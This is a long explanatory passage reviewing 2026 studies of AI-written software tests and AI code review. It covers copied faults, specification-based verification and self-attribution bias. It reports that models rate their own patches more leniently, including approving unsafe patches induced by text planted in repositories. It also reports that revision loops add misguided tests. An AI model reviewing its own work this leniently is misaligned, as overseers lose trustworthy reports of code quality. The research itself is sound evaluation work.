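Writing more tests didn't make up for the loss either. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it checked its own work and 4,374 from the description alone, yet the smaller set detected more faults. Line coverage fell noticeably only when the models saw the code alone. The drop was a few points in most cases, but GPT-5-mini's coverage fell to 83%. A replication study, *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026), found that coverage tracks fault detection well when models write tests from correct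 code, but not reliably when the code they see is faulty.

### Weaker descriptions

The advantage of the description might depend on benchmark descriptions being short and precise, which real requirements often aren't. Konstantinou and colleagues checked this on MBPP, using three altered versions of each description, all prepared by another research group. One version left out information, one used vaguer words, and one changed the sentence structure and formatting.

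Tests written from the altered descriptions still detected more faults than tests written from the original description and the code together. The average advantage was 14.0 points for the versions with missing information, 11.6 for the vague ones and 10.6 for the reformatted ones. Some models did better with an altered description than with the original, but not consistently enough to justify recommending vague requirements.

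This result is encouraging for teams with imperfect specifications, but it is easier to get on MBPP because the tasks are introductory exercises. A model can infer what a function that reverses a list should do from half a sentence. If a shop's specification for discounts on orders over $100 lost the word "over", a test writer couldn't tell, with or without the code, whether an order of exactly $100 should get the discount.

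The tasks in the main experiment are much smaller than typical software projects, and most of the models are small or inexpensive. Because the researchers chose hard faults, neither 14% nor 25% is an estimate of the share of faults that AI-written tests catch in practice.

### Faults that people made

In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (July 2026), Zhao, Zhou and Cohen studied faults from real Java projects, using Defects4J, a public collection that includes the faulty code and the developers' fix for each fault. They selected 318 methods (functions that belong to a class), which cover 233 faults in 17 projects. They required each faulty method to fail at least one human-written test, to make sure that the fix changed the code's behavior and not just its style.

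The eleven models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4, GPT-4.1, o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Coder-Plus. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet ran both with and without extended reasoning, which made 13 configurations. The prompt contained the method and some of the surrounding code but no separate specification, so the models had to infer each method's purpose from its name and context.

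One of the methods, `StringUtils.equals`, compares two pieces of text and should return true whenever their contents match. Java can store text in several kinds of object, including `String` and `StringBuilder`, but the faulty version used a built-in comparison that returns false if the second object isn't a `String`. A model that saw this version wrote a test that amounts to the first line below. The second line is the correct test.

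```java
assertFalse(StringUtils.equals("abc", new StringBuilder("abc")));
assertTrue(StringUtils.equals("abc", new StringBuilder("abc")));
```

The first test contains the right input to expose the fault, but its expected answer comes from the fault itself.

Zhao and colleagues count a test as misguided only if it passes on the faulty code and fails on the fixed code. They call a test effective if it fails on the faulty code and passes on the fixed code. This corrects an earlier measure by Huang and colleagues, who treated every test that passed on the faulty code as a sign that the code had misled the model. Correct tests often pass on faulty code too, as the shop's $150 test does. In the Java experiment, 93.8% of the tests that passed on the faulty code also passed on the fixed version.

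When the models saw the faulty code, they wrote an average of 138 misguided tests and 104 effective ones, out of about 3,540. When they saw the fixed code, they wrote 16 misguided tests and 304 effective ones. Seeing the faulty code therefore led to more than eight times as many misguided tests and about two-thirds fewer effective ones. Developers couldn't give the models the fixed code in practice, because it doesn't exist until someone has found the fault.

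People wrote these faults, so the loss came from seeing the code, not from the models' own tendency to make the same mistakes. Using a second model to write the tests therefore wouldn't remove this effect if that model reads the code first.

### Reasoning and the pull of the code

The Java results give little evidence that more capable models are better at resisting a misleading program. Models built for extended reasoning wrote more effective tests from fixed code than other models did, but also more misguided tests from faulty code. Across the 13 configurations, the two counts had a correlation of 0.90. Part of this is because some models write more tests of every kind, but the correlation was still 0.72 when Zhao and colleagues used each model's percentages instead.

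Two models ran both with and without reasoning, which allows a cleaner comparison. Both wrote more misguided tests from faulty code with reasoning turned on, since a model that follows code more accurately also reproduces its faults more accurately. Claude 4 Sonnet went from 149 misguided tests to 187, and its effective tests stayed at 88. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 114 misguided tests to 155, and its effective tests fell from 140 to 99.

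Two other studies found no such pattern. Huang and colleagues saw no strong relation between how well a model wrote code and how easily faulty code misled it. In the Python experiment of July 2026, detection fell by about 14 points in the coding session both for GPT-5-mini with reasoning and for DeepSeek-V4-Flash without it. Together, the results suggest that reasoning doesn't remove the problem, but not that it generally makes it worse. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, which may be better at noticing that code is wrong.

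Zhao and colleagues also looked at the probabilities that models assign to tests. For a test *T* made up of tokens *t*<sub>1</sub>, *t*<sub>2</sub> and so on (tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes), and a piece of code *C* in the prompt, their score is

*S*(*T*, *C*) = (1/|*T*|) Σ log *P*(*t*<sub>i</sub> | *C*, *t*<sub>1</sub>, …, *t*<sub>i−1</sub>)

Each test's score is its average log probability per token, and a score closer to zero means that the scoring model assigns the test's tokens a higher probability. Three open models computed the scores, and each scored only tests by models from other developers, so that it couldn't give higher scores to tests in its own style.

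With DeepSeek-V3 as the scorer, misguided tests had an average log-probability per token of −1.21 after the faulty code and −1.31 after the fixed code. Effective tests showed the reverse, averaging −1.30 after the faulty code and −1.23 after the fixed code. The other two scorers, Qwen3-Coder-Plus and GPT-OSS-120B, showed the same pattern. Over a test of 50 tokens, a difference of 0.10 per token makes the full text about 150 times more likely.

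Given the scores, it is hard to dismiss the result as an accident of which tests the models happened to write. But the scores aren't enough to tell why the preference exists, because a model would produce this pattern whether it had concluded that the code was correct or was only continuing in line with the text it had seen.

### Replacing the code with a description

When no specification exists, a test writer can't ignore the code, because it may be the main record of what the program should do. As a compromise, Zhao and colleagues propose two requests. The first has the model describe in words what the method is meant to do, without quoting the code, since it might be faulty. The second gives the model that description in place of the method and has it write tests.

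They also tried a more demanding version, in which the model first looked for logical mistakes and missing safeguards in the code, then described how a corrected version would behave. The table shows averages over the 13 configurations. The last two columns count the methods, out of 318, with at least one test of that kind.

| What the model saw when writing tests | Misguided tests | Effective tests | Methods with a misguided test | Methods with the fault detected |
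|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 138 | 104 | 62 | 45 |
| Faulty code and a generated description | 146 | 122 | 61 | 52 |
| Surrounding code only | 64 | 95 | 29 | 55 |
| Generated description instead of the code | 113 | 187 | 48 | 73 |
| Description written after a search for mistakes | 87 | 230 | 42 | 87 |
| Faulty code, with the same search for mistakes | 174 | 138 | 66 | 54 |

The description helped much more when it replaced the code than when it accompanied it. When the more demanding version, which included a search for mistakes, replaced the code, the models detected faults in 87 methods, almost twice as many as with the code alone. But when the models did the same search and could still see the code, they wrote more misguided tests than with no search. Step-by-step reasoning similarly failed in the Python study. Models that saw only the surrounding code detected faults in more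 methods than models that saw the faulty method.

One of the faulty methods inserted tooltip text into a web page without escaping special characters, which can break the page or let an attacker add code to it. The simple description didn't mention escaping, and the model wrote three misguided tests and no effective ones. After a search for mistakes, the description included escaping, and the model wrote five effective tests and no misguided ones.

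A description of faulty code can be better than the code because the model fills in what such a method normally does. To see how often this happens, one of the researchers and an outside annotator read 318 descriptions each from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Coder-Plus, written after a search for mistakes. Gemini's descriptions repeated the fault in 15% of cases and gave the correct behavior in 62%. For Qwen, the shares were 21% and 47%. The remaining descriptions did neither.

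The remedy should therefore work best where common practice determines the correct behavior. Most programmers know that two identical texts are equal and that text must be escaped before it goes into a web page. But common practice doesn't determine whether an order of exactly $100 gets a discount. A model that sees `amount >= 100` in the discount function would probably write in its description that orders of $100 or more get the discount, and tests based on that description would repeat the fault. For rules particular to one business, the team still needs a specification that someone wrote before the code.

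Testing on public code may also make the method look better than it is. Defects4J contains well-known projects whose corrected code and tests could be in the models' training data. Zhao and colleagues argue that recall can't explain their result, because rewording a task should make memorized answers harder to retrieve, yet the tests improved. That is reasonable, but a description of `StringUtils.equals` could also help a model retrieve the published documentation for the correct method. An experiment on private code would show whether recall explains the improvement.

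The more demanding descriptions also raised the share of false alarms, meaning tests that failed on both the faulty and the fixed code, from 16.4% when the models saw the faulty code to 18.2%. Because effective tests became more common too, about one failing test in five pointed to the real fault, compared with about one in six or seven when the models saw the code. A developer would still have to sort through many wrong tests to find the useful ones.

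### When misguided tests stay in the project

Zhao and colleagues also imitated a coding agent's cycle of running and revising tests by returning error messages to the model for three rounds. When the model could see the faulty code, its revisions added an average of 32 misguided tests and 18 effective ones, so a revision loop can make a test suite less trustworthy as it grows. When the model saw the description instead, its revisions added an average of 18 misguided tests and 36 effective ones.

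Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, followed such tests through the later history of three large Python projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They seeded faults into the code changed by 145 real pull requests and kept only the faults that the project's own tests missed but some other test could detect. A model then received the old code, the faulty new code and the diff, and had up to six attempts to write a test that ran the changed lines and passed.

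Between 8% and 17% of the resulting tests were misguided, depending on the project, while only 2.4% to 4.8% detected the fault. The second range is higher than it would be in ordinary use. Tests that detect the fault fail on the faulty code, so the model was trying to repair them, and an ordinary tool would have discarded the ones that the researchers kept and counted.

They then put the same faults into later versions of each project. After several more changes, 83% to 91% of the misguided tests still passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. In a simulation in which SciPy accumulated an average of 23 faults, 20 of them still had misguided tests at the end that would fail if the fault were fixed. Developer-written tests detected only 14% to 30% of the accumulated faults across the three projects.

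The faults were small mechanical changes to correct code, so the percentages may differ for faults that coding models make on their own. The experiment also assumed that developers accept generated tests without checking them.

### Faults that the tests never reached

A test suite can miss a fault because it never tries an input that triggers it, because its tests don't compile, or because they expect a wrong answer different from the code's. A detection rate of 14% therefore doesn't prove that models misread the task in the same way 86% of the time.

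The Java study gives an idea of how common these other reasons are. When the models saw the faulty code, they wrote a misguided test for an average of 62 of the 318 methods and an effective test for 45. For at least 210 methods, about two-thirds, they wrote neither, so they missed the fault without writing a test that confirmed it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly described the intended behavior of 198 methods, but its tests detected the fault in only 80 of them. Just 13 of the 198 had a misguided test, so misguided tests explain few of the misses. *On the Evaluation of Large Language Models in Unit Test Generation* (2024) examined faults that valid tests had missed and found that about 75% went undetected because no test supplied the necessary input.

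In the Python study of July 2026, the drop in detected faults from 25% to 14% when the models saw the faulty code is better evidence of copied mistakes than the 14% alone. The same models tested the same faulty programs, and the triggering rates described earlier suggest that a lack of suitable inputs didn't cause the drop. Copying can't explain the 75% of faults that the tests missed when the models had only the description, since there was no code to copy. In some of those cases the test writer may have misread the description independently, and in others it may have left a boundary untested.

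## Experiments in which tests are written from the specification alone

Hiding the faulty code keeps a test writer from copying its mistakes, but in the July experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, it raised detection only from 14% to 25%. The writer still has to choose inputs and work out the correct outputs, which the specification may not define.

### Wrong answers for the right inputs

Researchers can study the expected answer separately by giving the model an input that already triggers the fault. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, September 2026) did this with the same five models as the July experiment. The models wrote 233,300 programs for tasks from four public benchmarks. To provoke more mistakes, the researchers used descriptions with deliberate defects, such as missing or ambiguous information, for half of the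 programs.

In all, 73,785 programs behaved differently from the benchmark's reference solution. The researchers removed more than half of these because they were easy to expose. For each model and task, they then kept only the remaining program that the fewest tests exposed, which left 6,066 programs.

The researchers first collected tests written in the usual way, with the faulty code in view. They then selected small suites of these tests that scored well on line coverage, branch coverage (the share of each condition's outcomes that the tests exercise) or detection of small artificial changes to the code. On average, the suites triggered 32% to 39% of the faults but detected only 1% to 2%. They often did the equivalent of testing the discount function with a $100 order and expecting the faulty result, $90.

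The researchers then removed the assertions from the tests that triggered a fault and had a model write new ones from the benchmark's description, with the code hidden. For the discount function, the model would receive the call `total(100)` and the sentence "Orders over $100 get a 10% discount", and would only have to supply the expected price.

Detection rose by less than 7 percentage points on average. The largest rise, from 1% to 28.6%, was for GPT-5-mini's faults on BigCodeBench. For Claude Haiku 4.5's faults on the same tasks, detection rose from 2.4% to 4.0%. These figures are for the suites chosen with artificial changes. In the suites chosen by line or branch coverage, detection didn't change. Hamidi and colleagues attribute this to the inputs staying the same, but detection depends on the assertions, so it is odd that new assertions made no difference.

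Part of the shortfall comes from faults that the suites never triggered. In the best case the suites triggered 77% of the faults, and the new assertions caught a bit more than a third of those they triggered. The paper counts a triggered fault as detected whenever the assertion rejects the faulty output, so the assertions must mostly have accepted the faulty output in the remaining cases. Either they were too loose, or a model reading only the description arrived at the same wrong answer as the code. In the second case, the model would have shared the code's misreading without copying it from the code.

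The choice of faults may exaggerate this, though. A program that differs from the reference solution on very few inputs may differ only on inputs that the task description doesn't cover. Sion and April found such a case when they tried 20 benchmark tasks before their main experiment. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 19, and the only failure came from hidden tests that required a particular result for a negative number, which the task description didn't mention. If many of the 6,066 faults are like that one, even a careful reader couldn't have worked out the expected answer from the description.

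### Rules that the coding model never saw

Detection can be much higher when the test writer's specification explicitly covers the faulty case. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) gave coding models short tickets like those a developer might write in a hurry. One ticket was for a function `clamp(x, lo, hi)` that limits a number to a range. The full specification for each task, which the coding models did not receive, listed four or five rules. One of the rules for `clamp` was that the function must raise an error if the lower limit is above the upper one.

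Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 48 programs for eight such tasks, and 30 were faulty. Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests without seeing the code, under several conditions:

| What the test writer received | Faulty programs detected, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The ticket | 0 |
| The ticket, and a request to list the expected behaviors first | 2 |
| The ticket, and a request for twice as many tests | 3 |
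| The ticket, and a reminder to test invalid inputs and edge cases | 18 |
| The ticket and the rules, as a paragraph | 27 |
| The ticket and the rules, as a list with one test per rule | 30 |

The content of the rules mattered much more than their format or the number of tests. The reminder about edge cases was enough to get obvious ones tested, such as a request for page 0 of a list, but it led to a test of reversed limits for only two of the six faulty `clamp` functions.

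The rules also reduced false alarms. On three other tasks, tests written with only the reminder failed correct code in 33% of checks, compared with 0% for tests written from the rules. One of those tasks was to turn a positive integer into a spreadsheet column name. Without the rules, the model always tested 0 and expected an error, but the reference solution returned an empty string. When the researchers used functions from Python's standard library as the reference, the false alarm rate was 68% with only the reminder and 0% with the rules. A model that doesn't know the intended behavior in an edge case has to guess, and a wrong guess can make its test reject a correct program.

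Having the model guess again doesn't help much. For six tasks based on published standards, such as the format of internet addresses, the researchers combined several independent test suites written with the reminder. One suite detected 9 of 29 faulty programs, two together detected 15, and eight together still detected 15. A single suite written from the rules detected all 29. As the theory predicts, new sessions of one model kept missing the same cases.

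Explicit rules also kept faulty code from misleading the test writer. When the researchers added the faulty code to the prompt for 24 programs, tests based on the rules still detected all 24, while tests based on the ticket and the reminder detected none, down from 7 without the code. In the July experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, adding a task description to the faulty code barely helped. The difference may be that requiring one test per rule makes the model write down the case that the code gets wrong.

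These results are less relevant to shared misreadings than they appear, because the test writer had information that the coding model lacked. Most of the faults were therefore omissions that nobody working from the ticket could be sure to avoid. Haeri and Ghelichi repeated the exercise on HumanEval+, this time drawing the rules from the same public description that the coding model had received. Only 22 of 360 programs were faulty, and tests detected 13 of them with the rules and 14 without. The rules showed no benefit there, although 22 faulty programs are too few to rule out a small one.

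The size of the advantage is also uncertain. All 30 faulty programs in the main experiment came from five tasks. When the same model wrote tests for the same programs through a different service, the tests it wrote with only the reminder detected all 30.

### Test suites for whole applications

The tasks in the experiments above are single functions. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, October 2026) gave coding agents the specifications of 165 open-source command-line applications and had them write complete test suites without seeing any code. The specifications have a median length of about 5,600 words. Each application comes with reference tests and an average of 74 seeded faults, each of which violates one requirement. Most of the faults are narrow, and 73% make exactly one reference test fail.

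The agents also wrote the applications themselves from the same specifications, in separate runs:

| Model | Seeded faults detected | Valid tests | Reference tests passed by the model's own programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
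| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

Working from the specifications, the strongest models built programs that passed more than 90% of the reference tests. Only 4% to 6% of the tests they wrote failed on the correct program, but their test suites still missed almost half of the seeded faults.

A bad specification could also have produced invalid tests and missed faults, so the researchers had to decide which failures to blame on it. GPT-5.6 Sol first drafted each specification from the reference tests. Agents then wrote a trial program and a trial test suite, and another agent judged whether each failure came from the specification or from the generated work. The researchers had the specification corrected and repeated the process until it was blamed for fewer than 5% of the failing tests. The test was considered at fault if the most natural reading of the specification would have avoided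 the failure, even where the specification didn't state the behavior explicitly, though a person might call some of those passages ambiguous.

A second experiment gives better evidence that misreading wasn't the main problem. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote its suites again with a working copy of each application, so it could run the program to find the right answer to any test. The share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the share of faults detected rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%.

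The suites mostly failed by leaving things out. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about 80% fewer tests than the reference suites contain. For example, the specification of a code-search tool allows several files in one command, and the seeded fault makes the tool ignore the second file. Claude Opus 5 tested two files and caught the fault, while GPT-5.6 Sol tested only one. Opus 5 sometimes chose the right input but checked too little of the output. In one case it requested a setup script for the Elvish command shell but checked only that the script was long and mentioned some commands, so its test accepted a script for a different shell.

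Different models tended to miss the same faults. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash all missed the same 41% of the seeded faults. If their misses had been independent, all three would have missed only about 18% in common, the product of their individual miss rates (0.46 × 0.62 × 0.62). Some faults were hard for every model, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory.

Egashira and colleagues used the reference tests to check the programs and seeded faults to check the generated tests. They don't report how well a model's tests catch faults in that model's own programs, which is what a team relying on the agent would want to know. Opus 5's 55% detection rate for narrow seeded faults may not apply to the faults in its own programs.

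### A fresh session checks the builder

Sion and April compared tests a coding agent wrote for its own program with tests from a separate verifier, a setup closer to ordinary use. They used three small web services, each with a specification of ten requirements. They wrote the first themselves, a service for documents and payments with 14 seeded faults. To avoid relying only on their own design, they had Mistral Medium 3.5 write a room-booking service with 17 faults and Qwen 3.7-Plus write an equipment-loan service with 15. Each fault was one small edit to a correct program, and the edited program passed a few basic tests but failed a larger hidden suite.

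The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, received the specification and the basic tests, wrote a program and its own tests, and had up to five rounds to make everything pass. It did this five times per service. A verifier then worked in a fresh session, in two phases. In the first, it wrote tests from the specification and the name of the class to test, without seeing any code, and the researchers froze those tests. In the second, it could read the builder's program and add tests, but it couldn't change the frozen ones. It also received up to six altered versions of the program that its tests had failed to catch, so that it could write tests to catch them.

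| Who wrote the tests | Documents | Booking | Loans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% |
| Sonnet 5.5 in a fresh session, first phase only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 in a fresh session, second phase only | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% |
| Sonnet 5.5 in a fresh session, both phases | 92.9% | 100% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
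| GPT-5.5, both phases | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% |

The researchers registered two hypotheses before the main runs. The first was that the two-phase verifier would detect more faults than the builder's tests. The verifier did better on 11 of the 46 faults, worse on one, and the same on the other 34 (*p* = 0.006). The second was that changing the verifier's model would change its performance, for better or worse. The verifier did better with Sonnet 5.5 than with GPT-5.5 on 13 faults and worse on none (*p* = 0.0005).

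The second result is weak evidence on whether a different model is a better checker in general, because it compares only one pair of models, which may differ in ability as well as in training. GPT-5.5 also used about 70,000 tokens per run, compared with 126,000 for Sonnet 5.5, so it may have done less checking.

When both phases ran, the first phase detected 27 faults that the second didn't, and the second detected 7 that the first didn't, counting each fault once per run. Sion and April conclude that tests written from the specification account for most of the fault detection. But when each phase ran alone, the second did slightly better than the first, even though the verifier could read the code. This doesn't contradict the experiments with faulty code, because the builder's programs here were correct, so the verifier had no mistakes to copy.

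### What wrong tests cost

At first, between 7% and 11% of the verifiers' tests seemed to be invalid. After the runs, Sion and April found that their own software was responsible for 282 of the 323 invalid tests. It called every test without arguments, so any test designed to run with several sets of values crashed on every program. During one of the booking runs, the builder had traced the reported failures to the missing arguments and left its program unchanged.

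The crashing tests didn't count toward detection, so the defect made the verifiers look slightly worse than they were. When the researchers ran the tests properly, the two-phase verifier detected 221 of 230 faults (46 faults in each of five runs), the GPT-5.5 verifier detected 200, and the builder detected 196.

That left 0.7% to 2.3% of the verifiers' tests with wrong oracles. Even these low rates matter if a team releases a program only when every test passes, because one wrong test can block a correct program. In a hypothetical suite of 100 tests, each with a 0.7% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong test is about 50%. In the experiment, the two-phase Sonnet 5.5 verifier would have blocked 14 of the 15 correct programs with the defective software and 8 without it, while the builder's own tests blocked none.

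Whether a test is wrong can depend on which correct program it runs on. GPT-5.5 had the highest share of wrong oracles (expected results), 2.3%, yet its tests blocked none of the final programs once the software worked. The tests with wrong oracles failed on the reference program but passed on the builder's, which was also correct. The specification evidently allowed both behaviors, so a test that accepts only one raises a false alarm on the other. A person therefore has to review disputed tests before they can block a release.

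### Omission and shared misreading

The builder's programs were all correct, but its tests missed 34 of the 230 faults. This challenges the view that shared misreadings are the main weakness of AI-written tests. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) states a strong version of that view for reviewers without an external specification. It describes a coding model and a reviewing model from one family as "two samples from the same prior", so that together they miss about as much as either does alone. Sion and April's verifier was the same model as the builder, but it had the specification, and it caught at least 24 of the 34 faults that the builder's tests missed.

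A fresh session can help in this way because what gets tested varies between sessions. The verifier sometimes tested that the key for retried payments belongs to the user, which the builder never tested. The missing test does no harm while the code is correct, but if somebody later breaks that behavior, the builder's tests will still pass.

The two sessions also missed some of the same faults. The verifier missed 10 faults across all runs, and the published figures imply that the builder's tests had missed at least 9 of them too. If the misses had been independent, only one or two would have overlapped. One fault in the loans service accounts for 5 of the 9, and GPT-5.5 never caught it either. Using a new session for verification still reduced the number of missed faults by about 70%.

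The experiment couldn't have found a misreading of the specification shared by the code and the tests, however common such misreadings are elsewhere. Its designers seeded faults by editing a correct program, and didn't base them on the mistakes Claude Sonnet 5.5 tends to make. After an early trial, Sion and April also rewrote their specification to state four subtle interactions precisely, which removed some of the places where a misreading was most likely. With a strong model, a small service and a clear specification, the remaining problems are omissions. Hamidi and colleagues studied weaker models and faults the models had made themselves, and found that the tests' expected answers were often wrong even when the inputs were right.

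### Ambiguous specifications

Most software doesn't have specifications like these. When Egashira and colleagues replaced their specifications with the developers' own documentation for 30 applications, the share of faults that GPT-5.6 Sol detected fell from 25.5% to 4.0%. The model wrote 40% fewer tests, and the share that were valid fell from 86.7% to 75.4%. The number of failures per test caused by missing information tripled. These 30 applications had unusually extensive documentation, so results for a typical project might be worse.

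A vague specification also makes a test writer more dependent on the program. *RESTestBench* (Kogler, Dornauer and colleagues, 2026) contains 106 requirements for three web services, each written in a vague version that gives only the aim and a precise version that lists the steps and expected values. In some runs, the models could send requests to the running service and revise their tests, though they had little need to do so with precise requirements. When the service was faulty, revising the tests this way made them considerably less effective, especially with vague requirements. Hiding the source code is therefore not enough if the test writer can still observe what the program does and adjust the expected results to match.

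A model can try to fill the gaps in a specification itself. Haeri and Ghelichi had Sonnet 4.6 derive rules from the tickets alone and then write tests from those rules. The tests raised no false alarms but detected only 47% of the faulty programs, because the rules mostly restated the ticket. With a prompt that stressed errors and boundaries, detection rose to 100%, but false alarms rose to 33%. One invented rule required Roman numerals to be in capitals, so a correct program failed for accepting "iv". For the shop, a model could easily list "an order of exactly $100" as a case to test, but it would still have to guess the price if the ticket only mentioned a discount for large orders.

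The test writer can also report the gap and leave the decision to a person. In Sion and April's experiment, the first phase produced at least one open question in 91% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left five points open in the documents service. One was whether the service should ignore letter case outside the basic Latin alphabet, and the two-phase Sonnet 5.5 verifier asked about it in three of five runs. It asked in all five whether an empty key was valid for a retried payment. The builder, GPT-5.5 and the verifier that started with the code in view never raised either point. No verifier asked whether an administrator may read every user's documents, which was the researchers' example of a question a person should settle before release.

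## Experiments on models reviewing their own code

A test contains an expected output, which somebody can later compare with the specification. A reviewer that finds nothing wrong leaves no comment, so nobody can tell whether it misjudged the $100 order or never considered it. A model may also review code more leniently because it wrote the code. This leniency has three possible causes, and starting a new session can remove only one.

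When a model reviews code in the same session where it wrote it, its earlier replies and reasoning are still in the prompt. For example, if the model has just explained that a discount starts "from $100", that explanation is still there when it reviews `amount >= 100`. In a new session, the model reviews the code without the explanation.

A model may also recognize its own style and favor code written that way. Reviewing the code in a new session would not prevent this, because the style is still in the code. A team would have to remove the comments and change the names before the review, or use a different model.

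The model may also lack the knowledge it needs to see the fault, or have that knowledge but fail to apply it. In the escape formula, these gaps add to the covariance, while the conversation adds to *c*. Starting a new session does not change the covariance.

### The same patch inside and outside the conversation

In *Self-Attribution Bias* (March 2026), Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues isolated the effect of the conversation by having ten models, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, rate identical patches (sets of code changes) that appeared in different parts of it. The patches were attempts to fix issues from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues with tests that check whether a fix works. The researchers picked issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, to get enough failing patches.

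In the baseline, the model received the patch in a new session, as part of the user's message, and rated its correctness on a ten-point scale. In another version, the patch appeared in the conversation as the model's previous reply, and the user then asked the model to rate it. The researchers also had models write a patch and rate it within a single reply.

They measured how well the ratings separated passing patches from failing ones with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half:

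AUROC = *P*(*r*<sub>pass</sub> > *r*<sub>fail</sub>) + ½ *P*(*r*<sub>pass</sub> = *r*<sub>fail</sub>)

An AUROC of 1 means that every passing patch scored higher than every failing one, and random ratings would give 0.5. The AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated the patch in a new session, 0.92 when the patch was the model's previous reply, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in one reply. If each pair consists of one passing and one failing patch, the ratings put about 1 pair in 100 in the wrong order in the new session and about 11 in 100 in the single reply.

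Khullar and colleagues call this self-attribution bias, the tendency of a model to rate an action as more correct or less risky when the conversation presents it as the model's own. The bias is harmful because the ratings of failing patches rose more than those of passing patches. If every rating had risen by two points, a team could have offset the bias by raising its approval threshold by two points.

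Lack of knowledge can't explain the drop from 0.99, because the model rated the same failing patches low in a new session. But 0.99 is a surprisingly good score for a reviewer that doesn't run the code, and it probably isn't typical of all ten models. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Self-Attribution Bias* pointed out that almost all the models seemed to rate GPT-5's patches lower than those of GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model. That would be odd if the ratings generally reflected correctness.

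The researchers also studied how often models approve insecure code. To steer models toward unsafe patches, they planted text in the repositories. They kept only the unsafe patches that resulted, so every approval was a mistake. In one setting, the reviewing model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own work.

Telling a model who wrote the patch had almost no effect on its ratings. In new sessions, the average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other whether the prompt named the model itself, another model, or nobody as the author. Hiding the author's name from an AI reviewer therefore probably achieves little, and a new session should help even if the prompt states that the same model wrote the code. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more before rating a patch's risk didn't consistently reduce the bias.

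Work on reasoning problems supports the same conclusion. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how often models correct an error in their own output with how often they correct the same error from an outside source. Most of the models had a blind spot for their own errors, with a rate of 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports an average rate of 64.5% for fourteen open models, which fell by 89.3% when the word "Wait" was added to the output. A model that finds an error after this one-word addition already had the knowledge to find it.

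### Why stored examples make a reviewer look better

Developers often test a reviewer on stored patches written by people or other models. Khullar and colleagues found that such a test can miss self-attribution bias entirely. When they inserted another model's patch into the conversation as if the reviewer had written it, the AUROC stayed at 0.99.

Suppose a team runs a test like this and no failing patch scores above 6 out of 10, so the team lets the agent merge any patch the agent rates 7 or higher. In use, the agent rates its own patches right after writing them, and some of the failing ones get an 8. The team didn't see this problem in its test because the reviewer hadn't written any of the patches in it.

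The paper is inconsistent about which model did the rating in this comparison. According to a caption, GPT-5 rated its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's, but the text names Sonnet 4 as the reviewer throughout. Part of the gap between 0.99 and the lower figures could therefore come from using two different reviewers. The general pattern has broader support, though. Across many pairs of models, ratings shifted most when a model rated its own code.

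Asking for the rating in the same conversation costs developers less, because the provider can reuse text the model has already processed. The experiments used short, simple exchanges, so they don't show how large the bias becomes in a coding session that runs for hours.

### Does a new session produce a better review?

A developer needs a reviewer to find the faults in a patch, and a rating of how good the patch seems doesn't identify them. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested fault-finding with Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote 30 texts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten scripts for talks. Five errors were then inserted into each text, 150 in total. One error changed `>= 5` to `>= 6` in a function that counts business days, so the function counted Saturdays as business days.

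The same model reviewed each text three times under each of four conditions: in the original session, in that session again after a first review, in a new session with the original request, and in a new session with only the text.

Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. The reviewer in the earlier example, with 75% precision and 60% recall, has an F1 of 67%. A reviewer that finds every fault but is right in only 10% of its comments has an F1 of 18%.

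In the original version, from March 2026, a review in a new session with only the text had an F1 of 28.6%, compared with 24.6% for a single review in the original session (*p* = 0.008). A second review in the original session did no better than the first. Song concluded that the improvement came from separating the review from the conversation, not from looking at the text again.

In October, Song checked the session records and withdrew most of that claim. In one of the three same-session runs, 92% of the descriptions of findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the result files. Song couldn't confirm that they were unedited output from the model and excluded the run. The recomputed averages are:

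| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, text only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Original session | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session, text and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Original session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

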